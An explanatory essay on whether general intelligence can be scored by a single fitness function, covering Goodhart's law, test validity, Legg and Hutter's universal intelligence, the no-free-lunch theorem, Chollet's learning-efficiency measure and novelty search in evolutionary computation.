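# Defining a fitness function for general intelligence: IQ tests, exams and human feedback as measures and as targets

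## What a fitness function is and what it would have to score

A fitness function is a rule that gives each candidate in a group a single number, which a person or program uses to decide which candidates to keep or reinforce. The term comes from evolutionary computation, a branch of computer science in which programmers solve design problems by generating many rough attempts, scoring them all, discarding the worst and making altered copies of the best. For a bracket that should be light and stiff, an engineer can write the rule in an afternoon, because a computer can calculate both weight and stiffness. General intelligence, roughly the ability to do well at many different kinds of mental work, is harder to score. No instrument measures it directly, so people who want to measure it in schoolchildren or AI systems use IQ tests, exams and the opinions of human judges. The resulting scores might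 no longer be meaningful if candidates were bred or trained to raise them.

### A population of quiz answers

In a true-or-false geography quiz with eight questions, a candidate is a string of eight answers, and its fitness is the number of answers that match the key. Suppose an evolutionary algorithm starts with four random strings that score 5, 4, 3 and 2. It deletes the two worst, copies the two survivors, and flips one answer at random in each copy. If the copy of the 4 gains a right answer and the copy of the 5 loses one, the population now scores 5, 5, 4 and 4, and the average has risen from 3.5 to 4.5.

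Then do it again. The best strings survive unaltered, so the top score can never fall, and every imperfect string has at least one flip that would improve it, so the top score eventually reaches 8. From these four strings that takes about eleven rounds on average. The loop has no other parts: score, select, vary, repeat. (It can even run without absolute scores, since a verdict on which of two candidates is better is often enough to select by.)

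The winning string is the answer key. It contains no knowledge of geography and has no answer to a ninth question. If the breeder wanted something that knew geography, then knowledge of geography was the target, the quality the breeder wanted more of, and the quiz score was a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the target. The score may have been a decent proxy when the quiz was given to children who had never seen the key, but it was useless for strings of answers. The score alone can't show this difference, because a child and a string can both get eight out of eight.

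### Biological fitness, losses, rewards and evaluations

Biologists use "fitness" to mean something else, which in the simplest version is the number of offspring an individual contributes to the next generation. An online essay, *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, illustrates the difference with a breeder who owns 100 peppered moths and likes pale ones. The breeder lets all 36 moths with two copies of the "light" gene variant reproduce, along with three-quarters of the 48 mixed moths and half of the 16 with two "dark" copies. If each moth that reproduces passes on a hundred gene copies, the light variant goes from 120 copies to 5,400, a fitness of 45, and the dark variant goes from 80 to 2,600, a fitness of 32.5. The breeder was aiming for pale moths, not for a particular fitness value, and the two values measure afterwards how strongly that preference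 favoured one variant over the other.

In the wild, nobody even has a preference. When factory soot blackened English cities, dark moths were harder for birds to spot and left more offspring; when the air cleared, light moths regained the advantage. Rising average fitness isn't a goal of selection either. The essay accepts the well-known theorem of population genetics that average fitness rises over time, but points out that it assumes stable conditions and that average fitness can fall in real populations. For example, bushes that evolve trunks shade out their neighbours and spread, until the whole population consists of trees that shade one another and bear less fruit than the bushes did. So biological fitness is a record of who reproduced, whereas in computing somebody writes down a fitness function first and selection follows from it.

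Machine learning has several other scores that are easy to confuse with a fitness function. A training loss measures how wrong a model's outputs are on its training examples, and training calculates which small change to each of the model's internal numbers would lower it. A loss therefore has to be smooth enough to show a direction of improvement, whereas the quiz score only had to sort four strings. A reward is a number that a system receives after an action or a whole attempt at a task, and reinforcement learning makes the behaviour that preceded a high reward more likely. An evaluation score measures what a system can do without changing it.

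These labels describe how a score is used, though, and the same score can be used in different ways. If a company evaluates ten versions of a model on the quiz and releases the best, the evaluation has become a fitness function. If the company then rewards the model for every correct answer, the quiz is again a fitness function, but the candidates are now the model's own attempts.

### Three uses of a score

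These jobs differ in optimisation pressure, meaning how hard somebody selects or trains candidates to raise the score. Describing a system applies no pressure, as when a psychologist records how many digits a patient can repeat back. Choosing among systems applies some. A school that admits the ten highest scorers from a hundred applicants gets some able pupils and some who had practised or were having a good morning. Training applies the most, because it makes thousands or millions of changes to the system, each intended to raise the score.

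A score can describe an ability well and still be a poor target for training. For example, intelligence tests commonly include memory-span tasks, and a typical adult can repeat about seven digits. *Defining intelligence* (Gignac and Szodorai, 2024) describes two college students who practised this task. After about 250 hours, one could repeat 68 digits and the other 82, and the student who had reached 68 got to 106 after another 350 hours. If a practised span indicated intelligence in the same way as an unpractised one, this student would have had one of the most remarkable minds on record.

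The two students' practice with digits seems to have improved very little beyond their memory for digits. Norris and colleagues (2019), cited by Gignac and Szodorai, found that training people on digits did not improve their span for letters, and that practice with digits on a screen did not carry over to digits read aloud. Two students are a tiny sample, but Gignac and Szodorai report the same narrowness in people with long practice at remembering chess positions and in London taxi drivers who have learned the map of the city. A psychologist can learn something from the digit span of people who have not trained for it, but using it as a training target produces people who can repeat digits. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its target once people optimise it.

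### The target: intelligence, as distinct from achievement

Experts have never agreed on a definition of intelligence. Gignac and Szodorai note that when Sternberg and Detterman surveyed two dozen experts in 1986, they got two dozen different definitions. Legg and Hutter gathered about seventy in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007) and concluded that many of them express the same idea in different words. Fifty-two experts signed a statement describing intelligence as a very general mental capability that includes reasoning, planning, abstract thought and learning from experience. The psychologist W. V. Bingham defined it in 1937 as the ability of an organism "to solve new problems". Legg and Hutter define it as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They have also turned this definition into a formula, which *A Decision Theoretic Perspective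 on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes as a scalar measure of performance in decision making.

Their collection also includes Edwin Boring's 1923 definition of intelligence as what intelligence tests measure. Under this definition, any IQ test would be a correct fitness function, with no gap between proxy and target. But a person would also become more intelligent by memorising the answer key, which hardly anybody believes.

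Gignac and Szodorai object to the 52 experts' definition because it lists examples of mental abilities but not what unites them, and to Legg and Hutter's because it does not require the goals to be new. They define human intelligence as a person's "maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal successfully" using perception and thought. They include "maximal" because people often do less than they can. "Novel" separates intelligence from achievement, which is what somebody has learned in a particular field through instruction or practice. Intelligence and achievement are correlated in people, but scores on one account for less than half the variation in scores on the other.

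Whether a task calls for intelligence or achievement depends on what the person taking it has already studied or practiced, so a test's name does not settle which of the two it measures. Gignac and Szodorai think that the Woodcock-Johnson, a well-known American achievement battery, would be better described as an IQ test, since it includes material that people may never have studied. Conversely, the pattern puzzles of a typical IQ test become routine and easier to solve with enough practice.

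An AI system's training history is often a problem, because developers frequently train on material that overlaps with the tests. Gignac and Szodorai judged in 2024 that the evidence favoured "artificial achievement" over artificial intelligence. That judgement is old for this field, but the distinction between achievement and intelligence does not depend on which models are current.

A fitness function that scored intelligence would also need a supply of tasks that stayed new to the candidates through every round of selection. Once a candidate, or the ancestor it was copied from, has met a task and kept what worked, the task is no longer new and doesn't test the same thing. The quiz didn't meet this requirement, because it used the same eight questions every time.

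The usual stand-ins for general intelligence measure different things. An IQ test is a set of short reasoning, vocabulary, memory and speed tasks. Its score compares the test taker with other people of the same age, with the average set at 100. An exam tests knowledge and skills that candidates have had a chance to study, as the American bar exam does for law graduates. A human preference rating is one person's judgment of which of several answers is best, and developers of language models collect large numbers of these judgments to train on.

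### Reliability, construct validity and measurement invariance

Psychologists have spent a century working out how a test score can go wrong, and they ask about consistency first. In the plain wording of the US National Academies, a test is highly reliable if a student who takes it on two occasions gets very similar scores. The textbook publisher Macmillan's *Measurements, accurate and inaccurate* explains the errors with a bathroom scale:

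measured value = true value + bias + random error

An old scale adds 3 pounds to every reading, and it also sticks, which shifts each reading by a different amount. A person who weighs 130 pounds steps on it three times and reads 132, 134 and 131.5. The constant 3 pounds is bias, and the variation from sticking is random error. If oiling the scale made it read 133 every time, it would be perfectly reliable but still 3 pounds too high.

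A constant error is harmless in a fitness function. If a scale reads 3 pounds too high for everyone, their order from lightest to heaviest stays the same, and selection needs only the order. Random error does more damage because some candidates will reach the top by luck. An error specific to particular candidates is worse still. Navarro and Foxcroft, in their statistics textbook, imagine someone who steps on the scale while holding a sack of potatoes. The reading is the same every time, but it always includes the weight of the potatoes.

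Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the quality it is supposed to measure. An arithmetic test made of long, wordy problems falls short because it also measures reading. A test can also leave out part of what it is supposed to measure, as a driving test would if it never left the car park. A test can be reliable, meaning that it gives repeatable results, without being valid. According to Macmillan, the nineteenth-century surgeon Paul Broca filled skulls with lead shot and weighed the shot, which gave quite repeatable figures for their volume. That repeatability did not make the figures a measure of intelligence.

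There is no better measure of intelligence to check a test against, so the evidence for construct validity has to be indirect. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), which applies construct validity to AI benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems), lists several kinds of evidence. Experts can check whether the tasks cover every important part of the quality being measured. Statisticians can check whether scores correlate with scores on other tests of the same thing (convergent validity) and don't correlate with scores on tests of different things (discriminant validity). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts the last two checks to fifty-six AI benchmarks.

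Such checks seem to be rare. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review of 445 language-model benchmarks to argue that evidence of construct validity is systematically missing, and calls many benchmarks "largely useless". That conclusion is too strong, since a benchmark without such evidence may still measure the right thing. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) argues more carefully that contamination (test questions in a model's training data), gaming and marking errors all make benchmarks less reliable, but that reliability was never the final goal. Contamination is closer to a problem of validity than of reliability, because a model that has memorised the answers will get the same inflated score every time.

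The American professional bodies for educational research, psychology and educational measurement (AERA, APA and NCME) jointly publish *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. The *Standards* defines validity as a property of an interpretation of scores for a proposed use, and calls it incorrect to speak of "the validity of the test" without qualification. Each new use needs its own evidence, including use as a fitness function. Decades of data on what digit span measures in people who have not practised would therefore not justify training on it.

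Measurement invariance is the condition that equal scores mean equal ability in every group that takes the test. In symbols,

P(score | ability, group) = P(score | ability)

so that once a person's true ability is fixed, knowing the person's group does not change the odds of any particular score. *WISC-V Measurement Invariance According to Sex and Age*, a study of a children's intelligence test, puts the practical requirement this way: a test should show a difference between people only if they really differ in what it measures. A scale that reads 3 pounds too high only for people in boots fails the requirement, and anybody who used it to compare farmers with office workers would conclude that farmers are heavier than they are. The groups can also be generations. CLOSER's *Measurement invariance*, a guide from a British research partnership, takes the case of one set of questions about anxiety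 that two studies asked, one in 1950 and the other in 2010. If people in 2010 understood the questions differently, a rise in the average score might reflect the change in understanding and no change in anxiety.

The condition is hardest to meet when one group is people and the other is machines. In the geography quiz, a score of eight out of eight was some evidence that a child who had never seen the key knew where places are, but for the winning string the same score was evidence of about eleven rounds of selection.

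## Can general intelligence be written as one number?

In one sense, Legg and Hutter have written general intelligence as one number. They define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. This definition alone doesn't rank a dog against a chess program, since both achieve goals. To rank them, somebody has to list the environments, measure success in each and decide how to add up the successes. Legg and Hutter did all of this, but their number depends on how much each environment counts, and nobody has found weights that don't depend on somebody's choice.

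### From a definition to a sum

In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (2006), Legg and Hutter build their formula from premises they find in psychologists' definitions of intelligence. Few people would object to the first three. Intelligence belongs to an agent, meaning something that acts. It shows in how the agent deals with its environment, which can be as small as a game of noughts and crosses or as large as a world. The agent also needs a goal, because without one an observer would have nothing to judge.

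The next premise is that a reward can stand in for any goal. People can explain a goal to one another in words but not to a dog, so dog trainers use treats. Similarly, Legg and Hutter's environments send the agent a number at each step, and the agent's task is to make the total as large as possible. A heating environment might give 1 for warm, 0.3 for hot and 0 for cold or roasting. The goal can be almost anything, because the environment's designer decides what to reward.

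Psychologists' definitions also stress learning and new situations, so success in one familiar environment isn't enough. Legg and Hutter therefore include every environment that a computer program could simulate, the widest range they can handle. Equal weights on these infinitely many environments can't add up to 1, so some have to count more than others. Legg and Hutter's last premise is that simpler environments should count more.

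They defend this with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. An intelligence test might show 2, 4, 6, 8 and ask for the next number. Nearly everyone answers 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8 when k runs from 1 to 4, and its next value is 58. Test-makers mark 10 as correct because its rule is simpler, and Legg and Hutter want their measure to reward the same preference. The result is a formula they call universal intelligence:

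Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π (pi) is the agent, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the next action, or a probability for each possible action.
- μ (mu) is an environment, a rule that takes the same history and gives the probabilities of the next observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a program can compute and whose rewards add up to no more than 1.
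- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, averaged over chance.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it on one fixed general-purpose computer, the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. A 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024, an 11-bit environment has 1/2,048, and each further bit halves the weight again.
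- Υ (upsilon) is the total, the agent's intelligence, and it lies between 0 and 1.

The formula puts some easy cases in a sensible order. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue earns a very high reward in the chess environment, but its total is very low because chess takes a fairly long program to describe, which gives it a small weight, and Deep Blue earns little anywhere else. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions paid off scores higher than an agent that acts at random, and a version that remembers a little more history scores higher still. AIXI, a theoretical agent from Hutter's earlier work, scores highest. It weighs every computable environment by its simplicity and picks the action with the highest expected reward. It is hard to say where a person would rank. Legg and Hutter expect people to do well in extremely simple environments, but say it would take an experiment to find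 out how they do in complex ones.

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) wanted an absolute scale of intelligence, which IQ does not provide. They point out that IQ places a person relative to a group, whereas some machines could outperform others by many orders of magnitude and the group would change with every advance in technology.

Scoring an agent with one number requires deciding how much early rewards count against late ones. Suppose an environment gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent plays 1 and nothing when it plays 0. One agent plays at random throughout. Another plays 0 for 100 rounds, then 1 until round 5,000, and then plays at random. The random agent is ahead at round 100 and far behind at round 5,000. To avoid a separate setting for time preference, Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose rewards add up to at most 1, so each environment has its own time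 preference built in. Whoever chooses the weights on the environments therefore still decides how patient a good agent should be.

### A score that nobody can calculate

No program can compute K(μ) for every environment. Proving that a program is the shortest would require knowing what every shorter program does, and no general method can tell which of those run forever. Legg and Hutter admit this and suggest counting a program's running time as well as its length, which makes complexity computable. They note that an earlier test, José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test, had already used such a measure to produce sequence problems for people. The objection isn't fatal, because an exact definition can guide a computable approximation even if it can't be computed itself.

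Memorised answers are a harder problem. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that an agent can get arbitrarily close to AIXI's score by storing AIXI's actions for enough of the first steps in a table and then doing anything at all. Later rewards count for less and less in their version of the measure, so a long enough table captures nearly all of the score. Nobody could fill in such a table, because no program computes AIXI. But it would be a list of memorised answers, like the winning string in the geography quiz, and it would get almost full marks on a test of every computable environment. Legg and Hutter count this breadth as a strength of their measure because it doesn't rely on "a specific test subset which an agent might adapt to".

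### The weights decide the ranking

Suppose there are only two environments. Agent A earns 0.9 in the first and 0.2 in the second, and agent B earns 0.5 and 0.8.

| Weight on first environment | Weight on second environment | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.34 | 0.74 |

A's score of 0.76 is (0.8 × 0.9) + (0.2 × 0.2). The agents are the same in each row, but A comes out clearly more intelligent in the top row and B in the bottom row.

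If A had earned more than B in both environments, no choice of weights could have put B ahead. (The choice of weights matters less for people, because those who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others, the pattern behind the g factor.) Over all computable environments, though, no agent can count on being ahead everywhere. Leike and Hutter prove this by constructing an environment that favours any given agent. At a certain point, the environment gives full reward for ever if the agent being tested takes the action the favoured agent would take, and no reward for ever otherwise. Such environments exist for every agent, including one that does nothing, so every comparison depends on the weights.

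Universal intelligence weights each environment by the length of its shortest program, which depends on the programming language. If the shortest program for the first environment is two bits shorter than the shortest for the second, the first gets four times the weight, as with 0.8 and 0.2. A language with a short command for the second environment could reverse that ratio, and with it the ranking of A and B.

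By a known theorem, changing the reference machine changes every program length by at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of a translator between the two machines. This makes the choice of machine harmless for some purposes. For example, a program that predicts a sequence of digits by looking for simple patterns will make only a limited number of extra mistakes on a different machine. Here, however, the weights depend exponentially on program length, so a 30-bit translator could change a weight by a factor of about a billion.

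Leike and Hutter show how much the score can depend on the choice of reference machine. They take AIXI, which is supposed to be the most intelligent agent possible, and define an environment in which its first move leads to zero reward forever and any other first move leads to full reward forever. On a reference machine that gives this environment nearly all the weight, AIXI scores close to 0 and agents that make a different first move score close to 1.

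They can also keep the test the same and change the weights that AIXI itself uses. Suppose those weights make it very likely that breaking a certain rule brings zero reward forever. AIXI will then follow the rule for as long as it promises more than a tiny reward, so it never discovers that breaking it would not have had that effect. If the rule correctly predicts only one digit in three in a string of 0s and 1s, AIXI will do the same, which is worse than random guessing. For any agent that a program can compute, including one that does nothing, there is also a reference machine on which it scores almost as high as any agent can. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

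Legg and Hutter had expected that, for highly intelligent agents, switching from one simple reference machine to another would make little difference. Leike and Hutter acknowledge that their rigged machines are unnatural, but ruling them out for that reason requires a definition of a natural machine. Markus Müller tried to find one in 2010 by looking for a stable probability for each machine, based on how easily machines can simulate one another, and found that no such set of probabilities exists. Another approach is to require a short translator to some standard machine, but someone still has to choose the standard machine.

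The proofs show that bad weights exist, but not that two ordinary programming languages would rank any two real agents differently, and perhaps they wouldn't. Even so, Legg and Hutter's measure is not "unbiased" or "objective", two of the virtues they listed for it, because its scores depend on the weights the examiner picks. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) makes this dependence explicit by writing the weights as a separate part of the formula. An agent has the highest possible score exactly when it is the best agent for those weights, so the measure rewards an agent for sharing the examiner's assumptions about which environments are likely.

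### The no free lunch theorem

Could the examiner avoid choosing by weighting every problem equally? With a finite collection of problems this is possible, and David Wolpert and William Macready proved what happens in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997). Take a finite set of points, a finite set of values, and every function f that assigns a value to each point. A search algorithm looks at the points one at a time, never at the same point twice, and may use the values it has already seen to choose where to look next. Then for any two algorithms a and b, any number of looks m, and any sequence d of m values,

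Σ P(d | f, m, a) = Σ P(d | f, m, b), with both sums over every function f

Both algorithms are therefore equally likely to obtain any given sequence of values, averaged over all functions. If performance depends only on the values obtained, the algorithms also perform equally well on average.

An example with three closed boxes shows why. Each box contains a 0 or a 1, so there are eight ways to fill them. A searcher who opens any two boxes will find at least one 1 in six of the eight cases. Using the first result to choose the second box doesn't help, because whatever the first box held, each unopened box contains a 1 in half of the remaining cases.

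Equal weights therefore give every searcher the same score, so the score is useless for selection. Separating good searchers from bad ones requires unequal weights, which somebody has to choose.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) uses the no-free-lunch theorem to reject every definition of intelligence that covers all computable tasks. It paraphrases the theorem as the claim that no single algorithm works best for every problem, and adds that finite energy spread over infinitely many tasks leaves almost nothing for each. But the theorem weights all problems equally, so it doesn't apply to Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence, which gives simple environments more weight. An agent can also have a high total without being the best at everything.

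The usual reply to the theorem is that people and machines meet only a small and orderly part of all possible problems. Nearly all functions are noise. There are 2^100 ways to assign a 0 or a 1 to a hundred points, but fewer than 2^90 programs are shorter than 90 bits, so fewer than one assignment in a thousand can be described with a saving of more than ten bits over listing the values. Weather, grammar and chess all have patterns, and a method that exploits patterns can do well on them in exchange for doing badly on noise that nobody cares about.

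*The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, an older forum post, makes a version of this reply: nobody needs an intelligence that performs well in all environments, "just in almost all/most". The reply works if "most" means most of the problems that come up. It fails if "most" means most of all possible problems, because the theorem also implies that every search algorithm reaches a given standard on the same number of functions. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives the example of a car driven by AIXI, which nobody would want to ride in. Google's self-driving software starts with a good deal of knowledge about Earth, and would do better than AIXI on a road and worse in environments unrelated to driving.

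So the theorem doesn't prevent anyone from building a useful general learner. But to score general learners, someone has to list "the problems that come up" and decide how often each kind appears in the list, and those choices set the weights.

### Chollet's alternative: how efficiently a system learns

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then at Google, wants a definition of intelligence that can serve as "an objective function", or fitness function, for the whole field of AI. He thinks adding up skill is the wrong way to get one. A developer can give a system any level of skill at a task through enough built-in knowledge or training data, so that skill is little evidence of what the system could do with a task the developer did not foresee.

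Nobody is born knowing how to play chess, so a person who plays well must have learned, and probably used abilities that would help with learning other things. We can't infer the same about a chess program, because its skill may come from its programmers' intelligence. Chollet concludes that skill at a task shows intelligence only if the task itself requires learning new skills across a broad range. He therefore defines a system's intelligence as its skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how much new skill it gains from what it already knew and what it has been shown.

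His formal definition has many subscripts. For one task and one course of training, a simplified version is

contribution = task value × skill reached × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

and the system's intelligence is the average over possible courses of training and over a chosen scope of tasks. Chollet expresses the last three quantities as shares of the shortest program that solves the task. Generalisation difficulty is the share that somebody would still lack after finding the simplest answer to the training examples. Priors are the share that the system already contained at the start, and experience is the relevant information that it received along the way.

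Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a new game, with a difficulty of 0.6 for both. The first started with priors of 0.1 and needed experience of 0.2, so its ratio is 0.6 ÷ 0.3, or 2. The second started with priors of 0.4 and needed experience of 0.6, so its ratio is 0.6 ÷ 1.0, or 0.6. Both would get the same score on an ordinary skill test. The ratio also accounts for the practice of the students who repeated digits, because those hours count as experience in the denominator.

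Not all of these terms can be measured, however:

- **Skill** is the easy one. An examiner sets the task and scores the result.
- **Scope and task value** are not measurements at all. The examiner chooses which tasks belong and how much each matters, so the weights are back.
- **Experience** has rough substitutes, such as the number of examples or hours of practice. The definition counts only information that is relevant to the task and new to the system, which is harder to isolate.
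- **Priors** are harder again. Developmental psychologists can estimate what infants know early in life, and engineers can inspect a program's code and training data, but neither has an agreed way to turn the findings into a share of a solution.
- **Generalisation difficulty** depends on the shortest program that solves the task, and no general method can find that, for the same reason that nobody can calculate K(μ).

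In practice, a tester can try to hold priors and experience roughly equal for all test-takers and then compare their skill, which is the idea behind Chollet's ARC puzzles. The less equal the priors and experience are, the less reliable the comparison is.

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, also compares Chollet's measure with two other well-known proposals and concludes that the three measure different quantities rather than giving three estimates of one. Researchers at Google DeepMind rate systems separately for depth and breadth of performance, and a group of thirty-three authors scores them against the mental abilities of a well-educated adult. Doubling a model's training data might well raise its skills, and so its ratings on these two scales, while its learning efficiency, which Chollet measures, stays the same or falls.

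### LeCun and Hassabis on whether anything is general

LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks there is no general intelligence to score. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes a talk in Paris in which he calls the term artificial general intelligence a misnomer because human intelligence is "quite specialized". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports his comments on the podcast *The Information Bottleneck*, where he said that people think of themselves as general but this is an illusion. As evidence, he said that people are terrible at chess because they don't have enough memory to search through the possible moves.

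Goldfeder and colleagues argue that people feel their intelligence is general because they don't notice the tasks that are beyond them. In their account, evolution equipped people to survive in the physical world, so walking feels easy and chess feels hard, while for computers chess is easier than walking. Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best chess player in history, is good at chess only compared with other people, and programs that beat him are not particularly difficult to write. Bats navigate by echo, which people can't do at a high level.

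Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, answered on X in December 2025 that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted the no-free-lunch point that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in what it is learning. But he argued that in theory a general system can learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data, just as a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) can compute anything computable. Brains, he said, are approximate Turing machines. On the chess example, he granted that Carlsen may not play perfectly but found it amazing that brains evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess at all, let alone the 747.

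Goldfeder and colleagues reply that they doubt the comparison with Turing machines, and that it wouldn't matter even if it were true, because people have finite memory, time and attention and can handle only "a tiny sliver" of all possible problems.

The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests, since both accept that finite systems specialise. They differ over the standard of comparison, and neither standard would help somebody choose between candidate systems. Hassabis's standard would rate a cheap laptop as equal to a brain, because the laptop could also compute anything computable if it had unlimited time and memory. The other standard is the share of all possible functions that a system can handle, and people, Deep Blue and every other finite system would score practically zero on it.

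On the tasks people care about, which lie somewhere in between, Hassabis seems to have the stronger argument. A commenter under the forum post on general intelligence observed that people have specialised in hundreds or thousands of fields, such as chemical engineering and programming, before evolution had produced any specialised intelligence for them. Human learning evidently extends well beyond the tasks that shaped it. It may not extend everywhere, and LeCun is right that people are poor judges of where it stops.

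Even Goldfeder and colleagues end up with a single score. They propose that the field aim for "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", a system that can learn to outperform people at anything people do and can also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how fast it acquires new skills. This is close to Chollet's measure, as they acknowledge, but speed alone doesn't adjust for prior knowledge, so a developer could get a good score by building in most of the answer beforehand. They also say they have not yet defined which tasks count as useful and leave that to others, so the weights on the tasks are unspecified.

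### Agents that choose their own goals

Inventing chess is also a different kind of achievement from playing it. The formulas of Legg and Hutter and of Chollet score a candidate on how well it does, or how fast it learns, at tasks somebody else sets. *Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025) suggests that the search for a single objective may be misguided, because the ability to make new objectives may be an important part of human-like intelligence. Some of the best evidence from Gershman, a psychologist at Harvard, comes from children.

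In one experiment that Gershman describes, researchers put four- and five-year-olds in a room with pencils attached to the wall, some within easy reach and some that required a jump. Children told to fetch a pencil mostly took an easy one, while those invited to play a game to get one preferred the pencils they had to jump for. In another experiment, the researchers put a box of stickers at the end of a spiral marked on the floor. When told to get the stickers, all the children walked straight to the box, but when told to play, most of them followed the spiral. Adults do this too, and Gershman cites Bruce Masters, who held the record for the most pubs visited, with 46,495. There is no outside reason to want such a record, but a person who wants it can pursue it very efficiently.

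Gershman's term for a score that an agent could use to pick its goals is a subjective function, because it depends on the state of the agent and not only on the task. His main example is expected prediction error. For a given goal it comes to

U = V − V̂

where V is the reward that the agent can really expect from pursuing the goal, and V̂ is the agent's current estimate of it. Suppose an agent could earn 0.8 by solving a maze but its estimate is only 0.3. The difference is 0.5, so the maze is attractive. Once the agent has learned what the maze is worth, the difference is 0 and the agent moves on to something else. A goal that the agent rightly rates as impossible also gives 0. The agent is left with goals that are neither too easy nor too hard, and keeps finding new ones as it learns.

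An agent that chooses its own rewards might declare everything rewarding and do nothing more. Gershman answers that the agent would soon come to expect this universal reward, and the difference between actual and expected reward would fall to 0. An agent might also keep its estimates low on purpose, so that every reward was a pleasant surprise. He thinks it would lose too much real reward by learning so slowly. Both answers are arguments rather than results, and Gershman says that the framework is not yet a fully worked-out practical algorithm and that its performance with a vast number of possible goals is an open question.

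Expected prediction error might still describe how people choose their goals, but it would be a poor way to choose between people or machines, and Gershman doesn't propose it for that. Comparing two agents would require an external score, such as the number of different goals each achieves, and somebody would have to decide whether visiting 46,495 pubs counts as much as inventing chess. The subjective function itself would rank agents in the wrong order. An expert who knows exactly what the maze is worth scores 0, while a beginner who underestimates it scores 0.5, so selecting for high scores would favor the beginner.

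## Would a correct score be enough to find intelligence?

Suppose somebody settled all these choices and produced a score that always gave the more intelligent of two finished systems a higher number. They could use it to recognise general intelligence, but might still be unable to breed or train it. A search begins with candidates that are nowhere near intelligent, and a score that ranks finished systems correctly may be no help in choosing which of these candidates to keep.

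### Bacteria and IQ tests

*AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019) retells an example from Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, two researchers in evolutionary computation. Somebody tries to breed human-level intelligence by starting with bacteria and selecting the ones that do best on an IQ test. Every bacterium scores zero, so the breeder has no basis for choosing between them. The same will be true of their descendants for a very long time, because the test gives no guidance until a candidate is about as intelligent as a human child. Zero is a fair score for a bacterium, so the problem isn't the test's accuracy.

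An objective, the quantity that a search tries to raise, is sparse if nearly all candidates get the same score on it. The geography quiz was not sparse, because any imperfect string could gain a point by having one answer flipped. But suppose the breeder gave one point for eight right answers and nothing for seven or fewer. The same string would get the top score, but the algorithm could find it only by luck. A random string has a 1 in 256 chance of getting all eight questions right, and with a hundred questions the chance is less than 1 in 10^30.

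An objective is deceptive if the changes that raise the score lead the search into a dead end. In this small maze, X is a wall, S is where a robot starts and G is its goal:

```
X X X X X X X X X
X . . . . . . . X
X . X X X X X . X
X S . . . . X G X
X X X X X X X X X
```

The robot's score depends on how close it finishes to G in a straight line. The score correctly identifies a finished robot, because only a robot that reaches G can get the best possible score. But a robot that goes right from S improves with every step, from six squares away to two, and then hits a wall. The only way to reach G is to go up, across the top and down the other side, which takes ten steps. The first two steps take the robot further from G, and it has to get nine of the ten right before it beats a robot stuck at the wall. Keeping the highest scorers will therefore fill the population with robots that go right.

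Clune thinks that deception is the worse problem and that almost any score for an ambitious goal will suffer from it. He gives the example of the microwave oven, which came out of radar research. Rewarding engineers for devices that heated food a little faster each year would not have produced it. He accepts that a search can aim directly at a skill when the candidates are already close to having it.

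### Selecting for novelty

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, tested whether evolution could reach a goal without selecting for it. They evolved small neural networks that steered simulated robots through two mazes with dead ends near the goal. In some runs they selected the robots that finished closest to the goal. In others they selected for novelty, measured as the average squared distance from a robot's finishing point to the nearest finishing points of other robots, both current and archived. Novelty was therefore almost zero for a robot that stopped in a crowded dead end and high for one that stopped far from the others.

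Novelty is still a fitness function, but it isn't a proxy for reaching the goal, because the calculation doesn't use the goal's position. Lehman and Stanley also ran the same algorithm with random scores for comparison.

| Task | Selecting for novelty | Selecting for closeness to the goal | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 40 of 40 runs solved | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard maze | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
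| Hard maze with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | not tested |

In the medium maze closeness worked, but it took about three times as many trials as novelty, 56,334 on average against 18,274. In the hard maze it was no better than picking robots at random. (Lehman and Stanley give the number of successes as three in one passage and four in another, which makes no difference to the conclusion.)

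They also tried a harder task, in which a simulated two-legged robot had 15 seconds to walk as far as it could. Over 50 runs with each method, selecting for novelty produced an average distance of 4.04 metres, and selecting for distance produced 2.88 metres. Rewarding distance is deceptive here because the early robots that get furthest do so by falling forward. A robot that swings its legs rhythmically might be closer to walking, but selecting for distance eliminates it if it falls sooner.

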